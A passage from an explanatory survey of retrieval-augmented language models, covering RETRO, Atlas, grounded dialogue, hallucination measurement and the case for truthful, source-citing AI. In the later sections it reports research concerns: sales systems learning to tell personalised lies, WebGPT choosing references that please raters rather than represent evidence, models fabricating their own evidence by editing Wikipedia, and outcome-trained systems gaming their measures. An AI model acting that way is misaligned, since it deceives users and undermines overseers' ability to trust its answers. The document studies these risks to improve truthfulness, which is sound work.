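kNN-LM adds the neighbours' prediction after the model has finished its own, so the model cannot reason about the text it retrieved. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, trained a language model to read its neighbours instead. Their system, RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer), came from DeepMind.

RETRO trains only the language model and uses an unmodified BERT as its retriever, so it is not joint training in the strict sense. Borgeaud and colleagues kept BERT fixed so that they could encode a store of trillions of tokens once and find the neighbours of every piece of training text in advance. REALM had to re-encode its 13 million passages repeatedly, which would have been far too slow for a store of that size.

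RETRO splits text into chunks of 64 tokens. Its store holds chunks of the same size, each with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document, and indexes them by their BERT vectors. After each complete chunk, RETRO retrieves the stored chunks with the closest vectors, and a small encoder processes them together with their continuations. RETRO uses the encoder's output to predict the next chunk through cross-attention, which compares each position in one text with every position in another and draws in relevant information. Every third block from the sixth onwards has a cross-attention layer. RETRO predicts the first chunk of a text without retrieval because it has no earlier chunk to search with. During training, it excludes stored chunks that come from the same document as the text it is predicting.

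The training store held 600 billion tokens and the test store about 1.75 trillion, and a search took around 10 milliseconds. On the Pile, a collection of many kinds of text, RETRO with 7.5 billion weights predicted text better than Jurassic-1, with 178 billion, and Gopher, with 280 billion, on most of the test sets. Borgeaud and colleagues' main claim was therefore that RETRO performed comparably to GPT-3 with 25 times fewer weights. RETRO gained nothing on mathematics problems or on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, and they suspected that the retrieved neighbours did not help there.

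Searching by chunk also made RETRO's index far smaller than that of kNN-LM, which stores a vector for every token. For Wikipedia, RETRO's index took 215 gigabytes and kNN-LM's took 15 terabytes. When the RETRO team tested both on WikiText-103, retrieving from Wikipedia, the two models had similar perplexities, 18.97 for RETRO and 19.54 for kNN-LM, against 22.96 for a model without retrieval.

With the full store, RETRO's perplexity fell to 3.92, but this overstates the improvement because the store contained text that overlapped with the test articles, and RETRO could copy that text. To estimate the effect, Borgeaud and colleagues sorted test chunks by their longest run of tokens in common with the nearest training text. RETRO gained more from overlap than an ordinary model did, but it also outperformed that model on chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the training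 text. The researchers concluded that this leakage explained only a modest fraction of the gain.

An existing language model could also be converted into a RETRO model by freezing its weights and training only the new layers and the neighbour encoder. This took 3 percent as much text as the original training, and the result was nearly as good as a RETRO model trained from scratch.

RETRO's gains in predicting text carried over only partly to answering questions. Fine-tuned on Natural Questions with DPR's passages, it scored 45.5 percent, 15 points above a similar model without retrieval. Fusion-in-Decoder had reached 51.4 percent with about a tenth as many parameters. RETRO had learned to continue text with some help from retrieved passages, and the researchers suspected that it didn't rely on them enough when they contained the answer.

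One RETRO sample shows the same weakness. Starting from a sentence about beavers, RETRO with retrieval switched off soon drifted to frogs, golden retrievers and kangaroos. With retrieval it stayed on beavers, but it wrote that they build "their houses called beaver dams", although a passage it had just retrieved said that their homes are called lodges. In another sample, RETRO continued the opening scene of *Hamlet* almost perfectly because the store contained the play.

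### Atlas

By 2022, very large language models could learn a new task from a handful of examples. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) asked in *Atlas* whether a model must store many facts in its weights to do this. Atlas returned to joint training, combining the dense retriever Contriever with T5 as a Fusion-in-Decoder reader, in sizes up to 11 billion weights. It learned by filling in hidden words with the help of 20 passages. The model retrieved from Wikipedia and about 350 million passages from the wider web.

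Fusion-in-Decoder reads all its passages at once, so its prediction doesn't split into one term per document as the formula requires. The researchers compared four ways for the reader to teach the retriever. One used the amount of attention that the reader paid to each document, and another the damage to the prediction when they left a document out. A third applied the marginalisation formula to documents read one at a time. The one they chose, perplexity distillation, also has the reader predict the output from each document separately, and then trains the retriever to match

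target share of document z = p(y|x,z) / Σ p(y|x,z′)

where z′ runs over the retrieved documents. In the currency example, the sterling page's target would be 0.9. The marginalisation formula would instead pull it towards 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86, because that formula also counts the probability that the retriever already gave the page. The four methods gave similar results, and perplexity distillation was stable and cheap.

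Atlas, a model with 11 billion weights, scored 42.4 percent on Natural Questions after training on 64 examples, nearly 3 points more than PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. Training on the full dataset with a Wikipedia index raised its score to 64.0 percent, 8 points above the previous best.

Tests on a version with 3 billion parameters showed where the gain came from. The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions after fine-tuning on 64 or 1,024 examples per task.

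| Use of documents | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 10.7 |
| In fine-tuning only | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| In pre-training too, retriever fixed while pre-training | 39.9 | 45.3 |
| In pre-training too, retriever trained throughout | 45.0 | 44.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from pre-training the reader with retrieved documents. Training the retriever at that stage added 5 points with 64 examples and nothing with 1,024. Izacard and colleagues concluded that pre-training mainly teaches the language model to use and combine what it retrieves. REALM's tests had suggested that the retriever contributed more, but REALM started from a much weaker retriever.

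Adapting the retriever to the task did matter. With 64 training examples, keeping the retriever fixed during fine-tuning lowered the score from 45.0 to 36.8. Training only the question encoder, as in RAG, avoided this drop without changing the index, whereas refreshing an index of 37 million Wikipedia passages every thousand steps added about 30 percent to the computation needed for training.

### What the researchers promised

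All five papers express the hope that a model's knowledge could be updated. Lewis and colleagues wrote that models without a store "cannot easily expand or revise their memory" and described RAG's memory as one that people can both read and write. They demonstrated this by swapping one copy of Wikipedia for another. Khandelwal and colleagues wrote that a new collection of text could adapt kNN-LM to a new field without further training. Borgeaud and colleagues made the strongest claim, that updating the store may be enough to keep a model current and is "orders of magnitude cheaper" than training one from scratch. REALM's answer about the prime minister was an early sign that updating the store might not always be enough.

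Guu and colleagues argued that a model that keeps facts in its weights has to grow larger to cover more of them. RETRO and Atlas were attempts to go further and separate a model's skill from its store of facts, which *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes as offloading knowledge "from parameters into external memory". Such models need fewer weights, but their indexes can take up a lot of space. RAG had 626 million weights against T5's 11 billion, but its index contained another 15.3 billion numbers and took about 100 gigabytes of memory before compression. RETRO's full index took 93 terabytes.

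All four systems that read documents offered some form of provenance. Guu and colleagues wrote that users would need to know where an answer came from to trust it, and with RETRO a person can inspect or change the neighbours used for a prediction. However, RAG-Sequence summed over 50 documents when it answered questions, so an answer had no single source, though one can calculate which document contributed most. RAG also gave some correct answers that no retrieved document contained, and a reader could then credit a listed document that did not state the fact.

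Truthfulness was a smaller part of the case for retrieval. It was not among the stated reasons for REALM, and Izacard and colleagues mentioned hallucination only when describing other people's work on dialogue. Borgeaud and colleagues claimed that retrieval makes a model more factual, citing samples like the one about beavers. Their discussion of risks gave more space to privacy, because RETRO can copy private text directly from its store, although its operators can also delete that text.

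Lewis and colleagues gave factual accuracy as one of the main reasons for RAG. They expected it to "hallucinate" less than models that rely on their weights alone, because it drew on "real factual knowledge (in this case Wikipedia)". They also warned that Wikipedia, like any other source, will probably never be entirely factual or free of bias.

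## Conversation grounded in documents

In grounded dialogue, a program writes replies using the conversation so far and a retrieved text, though some replies need no text. A person who mentions loving ice cream may enjoy a fact about gelato or may only want agreement, and the program has to work out which. The survey *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) noted that question answering is only part of what a knowledgeable conversational program should be able to do.

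Conversation also led researchers to treat hallucination as a separate fault. A question in Natural Questions has a short reference answer, so an invented date counts as a wrong answer, but a remark about a footballer has no single correct reply, and any reply can contain claims that nobody asked for. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from BART, the language model that RAG used. Told that Thierry Henry was someone's favourite player, BART agreed that he was great and added that he was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. Henry is French and was born in 1977. The reply is friendly, relevant and fluent, so a score for those qualities would miss the errors.

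### Wizard of Wikipedia

Researchers first grounded dialogue in documents to make conversation more interesting. In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) complained that chat programs tended to "generate and hope", producing generic remarks from the knowledge stored in their weights. To train better programs, they collected 22,311 conversations between pairs of paid workers on 1,365 topics, including commuting and Gouda cheese.

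One worker played a curious apprentice and the other a knowledgeable wizard. Before each reply, the wizard saw the opening of the Wikipedia article on the topic, plus the first paragraphs of articles that DrQA's retriever had matched to the last two turns. The wizard clicked on one sentence and wrote a reply based on it, or chose "no sentence used", as in 6.2 percent of turns. In one conversation, the apprentice said they loved gelato, and the wizard picked a sentence about bacon ice cream and asked whether the apprentice had heard of it. Wizards were told not to parrot the text and to make the facts fun.

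Retrieving documents for a conversation is harder than retrieving them to answer a question. Apprentices asked a question in only 13.9 percent of their turns, so the retriever usually had to search using a remark.

Dinan and colleagues then trained models to take the wizard's place. Their best model for writing replies worked in two stages, first choosing a sentence from the retrieved articles and then composing a reply from it. On topics covered in training, its first choice matched the human wizard's 25.5 percent of the time, against 2.7 percent for random choice. Word overlap with the human reply rose from about 19 percent to about 31 percent when the model was given the wizard's sentence instead of choosing its own.

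People who chatted with the models rated how much they liked the conversation, from 1 to 5. On familiar topics, the model that wrote its own replies scored 2.92 with access to Wikipedia and 2.11 without it. A model that only picked replies from the training conversations scored 3.43, and access to Wikipedia made no significant difference to its rating. Human partners scored 4.13.

The evaluation measured knowledge by the replies' word overlap with the topic's Wikipedia article, and nobody rated whether the replies were true. The generative model scored 30.0 on this measure and people scored 11.1. The same model told a person looking for a new showerhead that the ancient Greeks were the first people to have showers, and then that the original showers were not man-made.

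### Counting false statements

Shuster and colleagues at Facebook counted the false statements that models made in conversation, whereas RAG's raters had only compared pairs of clues. Shuster's team compared retrievers, reader models and ways of joining the two. Their models searched all of Wikipedia, using the same copy as KILT.

The evaluation began with Knowledge F1, an automatic measure of the word overlap between a model's reply and the sentence the human wizard had chosen. With BART as the reader, replacing TF-IDF with DPR raised the score from 23.0 to 26.0 on familiar topics. Reranking the passages added up to 1.4 points more. Searching with only the latest turn instead of the whole conversation lowered one RAG model's score from 27.9 to 23.3.

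Among the readers, BART and T5 scored about the same, and both beat BlenderBot, a Facebook chat model trained on online discussions. Enlarging BlenderBot from 90 million to 3 billion weights lowered its Knowledge F1 from 23.9 to 20.2. Shuster and colleagues suspected that the larger model was relying on its fluency instead of the passages.

Fusion-in-Decoder, the best reader for question answering, did poorly at first, with a score of 22.5. Its retriever, DPR, had been trained on questions rather than conversations, and Fusion-in-Decoder does not train the retriever further. The researchers then tuned the retriever by RAG's method before passing its results to Fusion-in-Decoder, a combination they called FiD-RAG, and the score rose to 30.0.

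For the human ratings, researchers from the same laboratory judged 100 responses on topics absent from the training data. They saw the conversation, the human wizard's reply with its source sentence, and the retrieved document that shared the most words with the model's reply. They labeled a reply "knowledgeable" if it contained some correct information and "hallucination" if some of it was false or mixed up different ideas, and they could also answer "unclear". The table gives the percentage of replies with each label. All the models in it use BART.

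| Model | Passages | Engaging | Knowledgeable | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 0 | 85.5 | 34.1 | 68.2 |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 71.2 | 94.9 | 9.6 |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 77.4 | 93.2 | 17.0 |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 81.9 | 88.7 | 21.5 |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 78.0 | 96.1 | 7.9 |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 19.8 |

FiD-RAG reduced hallucinated replies from 68.2 percent to 7.9 percent. The paper describes this as a reduction of over 60 percent, which fits the drop in percentage points, but the proportional reduction was about 88 percent. The two labels can apply to the same reply, such as one with a correct fact and a false one, which is why RAG-Token's figures with five passages add up to more than 100 percent.

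BART without retrieval was the most engaging model in the study but also hallucinated the most, so tuning a chat program only for engagement could have produced the least accurate one. Extra passages had improved Fusion-in-Decoder's answers to questions, but in conversation FiD-RAG hallucinated more with 25 passages than with 5. RAG-Token, which can mix documents within a reply, hallucinated more than RAG-Sequence, which cannot. Combining documents makes it easier to attribute a fact about one person to another.

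With so few replies, the gap between 7.9 and 9.6 means little, and the raters worked at the laboratory whose models they judged. The fall from 68.2 is far too large for either limitation to explain.

### Human replies without support

Models like these learn to imitate the wizards, and the wizards often went beyond their text. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, had two linguists compare 200 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia's training data with the sentence each wizard had chosen. A reply counted as hallucinated if the sentence did not fully support it, even if it was true. The linguists found that 19.7 percent were hallucinated throughout and another 42.3 percent in part. Crowdworkers who judged 4,000 replies found 74.4 percent wholly or partly hallucinated. Two similar datasets had the same problem: Topical-Chat and CMU-DoG,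 which is about films.

About half of the hallucinated replies in Wizard of Wikipedia disclosed opinions, feelings or experiences. Such disclosures are natural for the human wizards, who were told to be engaging, but odd from a program. For example, one of Dinan and colleagues' models told a person that it usually made its toga out of a bed sheet and wore sandals with it.

Dziri and colleagues then trained three models on each dataset, supplying the relevant text each time so that retrieval errors could not cause hallucinations. The models were GPT-2, an OpenAI language model; DoHA, which is built on BART; and CTRL, a version of GPT-2 steered towards objective, supported sentences. The table gives the percentage of replies that were wholly or partly hallucinated.

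| Dataset | People | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0 | 81.2 | 68.5 | 36.0 |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5 | 81.5 | 72.5 | 67.0 |
| Topical-Chat | 63.9 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 65.2 |

GPT-2 and DoHA amplified hallucination on every dataset. CTRL reduced it on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 42 percent of its replies there were "uncooperative", meaning that the source text supported them but they ignored the conversation, often because CTRL copied its source. Dziri and colleagues suggested several reasons for the amplification, including patterns learned from internet text and the way models build on their own earlier words, but tested none of them.

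These rates aren't comparable to Shuster and colleagues' 7.9 percent, because Shuster's raters looked for false statements and Dziri's looked for unsupported ones. Only Dziri's raters would count a true fact from the wizard's own memory as a hallucination. Both findings can be true, since a model that retrieves may make fewer false statements and still learn from its training data to say things its source doesn't support.

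### Searching the live web

FiD-RAG also described Thierry Henry to the fan as the current manager of the French club Monaco. Henry had left by then, but Shuster and colleagues explained that he had held the post at the date of their copy of Wikipedia.

In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021) replaced the fixed document store with a search engine. One model turns the conversation into a search query. The engine, Microsoft's Bing in their tests, returns pages, and a Fusion-in-Decoder model reads five of them and writes the reply. To train both models, they collected 9,633 conversations by repeating the wizard game with web search. Wizards searched in about 85 percent of their turns, and only 8.56 percent of their searches led to Wikipedia.

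Word overlap with human replies hardly changed. In live conversations, crowdworkers rated the searching model's replies engaging 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.9 percent for the same model without search, and knowledgeable 46.5 percent of the time, compared with 38.6 percent. They marked 5.3 percent of its replies as factually incorrect, compared with 7.1 percent. With about 760 replies from each model, that is roughly 40 errors compared with 54, so the difference could be due to chance.

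The figure of 7.1 percent for a BART model without retrieval is also hard to reconcile with the 68.2 percent in Shuster and colleagues' study. The topics, training and judges all differed. Komeili's crowdworkers ticked boxes while they chatted, whereas Shuster's researchers had a reference text. People enjoying a conversation may not notice most false statements, which would make their ratings a poor measure of truth.

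Komeili and colleagues published examples of their model's failures as well as its successes. The model credited the singer Bruno Mars with work on the song "Bodak Yellow" after mixing up evidence about his other collaborations with Cardi B. It left the name of a concert venue out of a search query, and it attributed a research paper to the people who wrote a related one. Sometimes it found the right page but still wrote a generic reply. Komeili and colleagues also warned that web pages may contain false information, a problem they left to research on fact-checking.

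Facebook built this kind of search into BlenderBot 2 in 2021, along with a long-term memory of what the user had said in earlier conversations.

### Checking a draft

Google's LaMDA reversed the order, writing first and searching afterwards. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a dialogue model with 137 billion parameters that can use a search system, a calculator and a translator.

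In one conversation, a researcher asked LaMDA for its opinion of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. LaMDA's draft praised them and added that she had influenced Miró. The claim is implausible, since Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. LaMDA then entered a research phase and sent "Miró and Gascoigne" to the toolset. The first result described her late start as an artist. LaMDA repeated the query and got the next result, which mentioned that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. The final reply dropped Miró, mentioned the flower arrangement and gave a link. LaMDA could send up to four queries before it had to answer.

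LaMDA learned this from crowdworkers who used the same tools to research the claims in its replies, then rewrote the replies. They left alone statements that were common sense or about a character LaMDA was improvising. When the researchers gathered ratings of its claims, they also accepted any claim that three crowdworkers all believed to be true. This saves work, but it could also let a popular misconception through.

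Thoppilan and colleagues scored the result on groundedness:

groundedness = replies whose claims about the world have support in authoritative sources / all replies that make claims about the world

LaMDA's groundedness score is the percentage of replies with support, counting only replies that make claims about the outside world. Replies like "That's a great idea" are left out, so a cautious program could score well by claiming very little. The team therefore also measured informativeness, which divides the number of supported replies by the number of all replies. If 40 of 100 replies make claims and 30 of those have support, groundedness is 75 percent and informativeness is 30 percent. Dziri and colleagues' study counts "I baked three cakes last week" against a model, while LaMDA's raters treated it as part of a persona and ignored it.

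LaMDA scored 73.2 percent on groundedness, the share of its replies with claims that known sources supported. It gave a web address for 65 percent of the replies that needed one. It was more informative than crowdworkers without search tools but far less informative than those with them. The researchers acknowledged that agreement with a known source does not guarantee accuracy, though it lets a person judge the reply by the source's reliability. Later in 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow also displayed evidence for its replies.

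### BlenderBot 3 in public

Most of these systems were used only in research, where paid workers talked about assigned topics. In August 2022, Meta (formerly Facebook) released BlenderBot 3 on a website open to adults in the United States. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that paid workers may not reflect what ordinary users want, and they planned to use public conversations to improve the system.

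BlenderBot 3 is a single model with 175 billion weights that carries out a series of steps, with a code in the input to mark each one:

1. It decides whether the latest message calls for a search. In training, it learned to search for factual questions, and in casual chat to search only when the context named some person or thing.
2. If so, it writes a query for a search engine called Mojeek.
3. It copies out a relevant stretch from the pages that come back. Meta made this step pure copying to avoid invented facts.
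4. It may also recall something from its notes on the user.
5. It writes the reply, with the copied text and any recalled note in view.

Crowdworkers in a controlled test rated 64.8 percent of BlenderBot 3's replies as good, compared with 33.2 percent for BlenderBot 2. Size explained only part of the improvement, because OPT-175B, the model Meta started from, reached 43.0 percent when prompted with a few examples. Feedback that identified which step had failed, such as writing the search query, improved the models more than comments on the final reply.

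Within days of the launch, journalists reported that BlenderBot 3 had repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and false claims about the 2020 presidential election. It told the BBC that Mark Zuckerberg's company, Meta, exploited people for money. Microsoft had similar trouble with Bing Chat the following year.

Meta had added a separate classifier to guard against offensive replies. It checked both sides of the conversation and changed the subject when it detected something unsafe, with a keyword list as a backup. The classifier was trained on toxic comments and attempts to provoke chatbots, so a politely worded falsehood could get through. Users could mark a reply with a thumbs down, but the form had a single option for "Nonsensical / Incorrect", so it did not separate confident false claims from gibberish.

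The copying step could not prevent this either. It keeps the model from inventing a fact at that point, but the model copies whatever a web page contains and still writes the final reply freely. Readers can't tell from the published replies alone which came from a search and which from the weights.

The remark about Zuckerberg is the hardest to classify. No document settles whether a company exploits people, but a search will find many pages that say it does. Dziri and colleagues would not count a reply based on one of those pages as a hallucination, because the page supports it. But the reply states one writer's opinion as if it were the program's. BlenderBot 3 let users click on a message to see the query, the chosen page and the copied text, so the person in the conversation could trace such a remark to its source, though people who saw it quoted in the news could not.

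## Evidence as a route to truthful AI

Most researchers who grounded dialogue in documents wanted to make chat programs more knowledgeable and engaging. In 2021, another group took up retrieval because they worried that AI systems would deceive people.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) warns that a system that sells products could learn to write the sentences most likely to lead to a sale. If its training doesn't reward truth, many of those sentences may be false, and one system could tell personalised lies to millions of people. This could happen without anyone intending it, if the owner wants more clicks and the system learns which kinds of plausible sentences get them.

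OpenAI's WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by searching the web and quoting its sources. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) credits two AI safety researchers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, with suggesting the project. Jacob Hilton, who helped lead it, also worked on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

### Truthful and honest systems

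In *Truthful and honest AI*, a request for research proposals, Owain Evans distinguished truthful AI systems from honest ones. A truthful system avoids making false statements, while an honest system asserts only what it believes. A system that believes the Earth is flat and says so is honest but not truthful. One that believes the Earth is flat but calls it round to do better on science quizzes is truthful but not honest.

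A system can be truthful without having much knowledge, since it can give a vague answer or refuse to answer. It is most useful if it also has a lot of knowledge and provides it in its answers.

To check whether an AI system is honest, people have to know what it believes, and it is unclear what belief means for a model like GPT-3. If the model can predict that a scientist would answer "yes" to a question and a layperson "no", it is hard to say which answer it believes. Evans and colleagues therefore proposed holding AI systems to truthfulness. They also noted that a system rewarded for making a false statement could pass an honesty check by coming to believe it. No system can be right about everything, so they proposed that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that current systems should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

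Evans argues that truthful systems could also make advanced AI safer. The effects of an advanced system's actions may be too complicated for people to evaluate. If the system reliably reported those effects, its developers could consider the reports when deciding what to reward in training.

### TruthfulQA

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) distinguished two reasons why models make false statements. The first is that a model has not learned a task well enough. When asked for 1,241 × 123, for example, GPT-3 answered 14,812, but the product is 152,643. The second is that a false answer can be likely under the model's training text, which makes it an imitative falsehood. GPT-3 answered that anyone who smashes a mirror will have seven years of bad luck, a superstition that people often write down. Because larger models predict text better, Lin and colleagues expected them to make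 fewer mistakes of the first kind but more imitative falsehoods.

TruthfulQA tests this with 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. The researchers began with questions that some people would answer wrongly and dropped those that the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it made no false claim, so "No comment" passed. They scored separately whether an answer was informative.

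The best model, the largest GPT-3 with instructions that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58 percent of the questions. Only 21 percent of its answers were both truthful and informative, so many of its truthful answers were uninformative. A person who answered 250 of the questions was truthful on 94 percent of them, and both truthful and informative on 87 percent. That person could use the internet and the models couldn't, so part of the gap may reflect access to sources.

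Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, an open counterpart to GPT-3, was 17 percent less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, for example, the smallest of four GPT-3 models answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. A model with 6.7 billion weights answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

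Lin and colleagues had dropped questions that the largest GPT-3 got right, which could have produced this result. But GPT-Neo/J, which they had not used to choose questions, showed the same decline. They also changed one to three words in the questions to turn them into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on those. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference, so the falsehoods came mostly from the subjects of the questions and not from their wording.

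Some people may find the mirror question unfair, because someone who asks it might want to hear about the superstition. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten blog post that retells the example, the complaint about the larger model's answer at first seems like a nitpick. Other examples are harder to dismiss, such as GPT-3's answer that coughing can help stop a heart attack.

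### The argument for answers with evidence

The argument for retrieval has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that learns only by imitating human text will give some false answers, and making it larger won't remove them.
2. People can't reliably judge whether an arbitrary claim is true, but they can check whether a source supports it.
3. Developers should therefore have models cite sources, and train and judge the models on how well the sources support their answers.

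The main alternative to pure imitation was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they rated highly. If the raters can't recognise a false answer, training may reward it.

Evans and colleagues called their argument for the first premise speculative and limited it to language models trained without modifications. They expected larger models to develop a better implicit understanding of what makes statements true, which further training might bring out.

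Results up to 2022 fit this view. DeepMind's Gopher was larger than GPT-3 but answered only 31 percent of the questions truthfully with a standard question-answering prompt. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models from several laboratories, including some trained with human feedback, which did better, though the best was still far behind the human participant. For WebGPT, unlike GPT-3, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose with model size. Larger models were therefore not necessarily less truthful once their training went beyond imitation. These results don't describe the assistants of 2026.

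In support of the second premise, Nakano and colleagues argued that judging whether a claim is true may take expertise and independent research, because claims can be technical, subjective or vague. Comparing a claim with a source is easier, and raters can follow a clear procedure, which helps them agree. Dialogue studies by Shuster's and Komeili's teams had already suggested that people miss errors when they have nothing to check against. Nakano and colleagues found that even their own raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations.

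Checking whether evidence supports an answer still takes skill. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a version of Gopher trained to back each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. The researchers kept only raters whose preferences between answers matched their own in at least 85 percent of test cases. Some true claims also have no short quotation to support them. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", a system would have to list every president's occupations.

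Evans and colleagues pointed out that people may one day have as much trouble judging claims from AI systems as a hunter-gatherer would have judging whether birds evolved from dinosaurs. Giving the hunter-gatherer a paper on fossils would not help much.

### Supported but false

The conclusion holds only if support is a good guide to truth. WebGPT answered the mirror question well, saying that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you. But when asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true, citing an unreliable source.

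Menick and colleagues tested the connection between evidence and truthfulness by scoring GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA in two ways. Raters who saw the quotations judged 59.3 percent of the answers both plausible and supported. Raters who saw the answers without quotations, alongside TruthfulQA's own right and wrong answers, judged only 22.4 percent truthful. The table compares GopherCite with Gopher, which answered without documents.

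| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 31.0 | 82.2 | 21.2 |
| GopherCite | 22.4 | 96.9 | 22.2 |

GopherCite was less truthful than Gopher mainly because it gave fewer uninformative answers. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative hardly changed, so the quotations barely improved accuracy on these questions.

One question was what drinking Red Bull gives you. GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gives the company's slogan. The raters accepted the quotation as support, although several of their comments showed they knew such claims weren't literally true. Menick and colleagues explained that a truthful system would have had nothing to quote if nobody had written a page denying that Red Bull makes people grow wings. But people do write articles to debunk popular myths. GPT-3 repeated the myth that people use only 10 percent of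 their brains, while GopherCite found an article that refuted it and answered "all of it".

An accurate quotation can also mislead. For example, a study may look convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. Nakano and colleagues warned that their training gave WebGPT an incentive to pick references that raters would find convincing, even if they didn't represent the evidence fairly. WebGPT already tended to accept the assumptions in a question. One possible remedy is debate, in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but Nakano and colleagues also warned that people might rely on it too much because its citations made its answers look more authoritative.

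A supported answer may not be honest either. GopherCite writes its answer before the quotation, and Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure that the quotation was the real reason for the answer. Unlike AskMSR at TREC, GopherCite at least has the documents in its input when it writes the answer. A system that believes the Earth is round could still tell a person that it is flat and quote a flat-Earth website word for word. The quotation would support an answer that is neither true nor honest.

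### Where reliable sources come from

Evans and colleagues listed retrieval among the promising ways to make models more truthful, but noted that it moves much of the problem to building reliable sources. They thought this division of work might be helpful because people could, for example, check a textbook once and a system could then use it for thousands of answers. But a system that answers only questions close to its reliable sources will be less useful.

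They also expected that AI systems would eventually write most of the text on the web, which could make that text hard to filter for accuracy. If one model invents a figure, a website publishes it and a second model retrieves and cites the page, a person who follows the citation will find a page that supports a figure nobody measured.

Menick and colleagues pointed out that a list of approved sources would not be enough, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list could cover every claim that people care about. Models might also create their own evidence. Nakano and colleagues gave the example of a model that can fill in web forms and edits Wikipedia to produce a reliable-looking reference. If a model ever did this by chance, reinforcement learning would probably encourage it. WebGPT could only search and follow links, so Nakano and colleagues considered the risk from it very low.

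### Practice for aligning stronger systems

*Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (Hilton, 2022) presents truthful language models as practice for the harder problem of building aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that is about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks and does what people intend. Hilton wanted models that rarely state negligent falsehoods but are still as useful as their competitors. As a rough target, 99.9 percent of the claims a model makes without hedging in ordinary use should be free of negligent falsehoods.

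Hilton argued that making language models truthful resembles the larger goal of aligning more advanced AI. In both, rare failures matter and a safe system has to compete with less safe ones. Simple human ratings also stop being enough at some point, and he saw signs of this with WebGPT. He focused on negligent falsehoods because a model that repeats a falsehood it could have recognised has failed to do what people want, whereas other errors may only show that it lacks knowledge. He found retrieval useful partly because references made answers easier to evaluate.

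Hilton responded to the concern that letting models browse the web sets a bad precedent for giving AI systems access to the outside world. He replied that only very heavy restrictions would make models much safer, and that it was better to find the risks while the stakes were low. He thought that training models on tasks with real-world effects needed more care. Two other objections were that companies might do this work anyway because truthful models are valuable, and that the work could draw more investment into larger models. Hilton thought that a purely commercial version of WebGPT would have put much less emphasis on human feedback.

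The most serious objection came from a reader who expected that simple methods would soon produce honest answers to more than 90 percent of people's questions. Developers might then treat alignment as nearly solved, even though almost the whole problem could lie in the remaining questions. Hilton proposed searching for cases where the model fails and training it on them. The reader replied that this would only add harder examples of the same kind and wouldn't prepare a model for a very different future. Another reader compared such methods to the ways of getting small children to believe in Santa, which stop working when the children grow up. Hilton agreed that the project's value could depend on avoiding these mistakes.

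Ought (2022), which built the research assistant Elicit, preferred to supervise how a system reaches its answers. It distinguished outcome-based systems, which learn from judgments of their final results, from process-based systems, which break a task into steps that people can understand and supervise. For example, an outcome-based business adviser learns from which past decisions made money, while a process-based one learns to propose decisions that a supervisor judges sound beforehand. AI tools help the supervisor examine these proposals.

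Ought gave two reasons for this preference. Developers can supervise reasoning about long-range forecasts or policy decisions, where they can't wait for the outcome. In the long term, systems that learn from outcomes may also find ways to game the measure. A model that picks quotations to please raters is a small example. WebGPT combined the two approaches. It learned to browse by imitating people's steps, then improved through ratings of its finished answers. One reader of Ought's post doubted that developers should spend their limited budget for human supervision on complicated processes, and thought specifying the desired outcome more carefully might be better.

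## Models trained to browse and cite

A citation helps people check an answer only if the model used the cited document to write it. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, found that one of the best systems of the time hardly used the documents it retrieved. Long-form question answering means answering an open question with a paragraph. Their questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a dataset drawn from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as how jellyfish function without brains.

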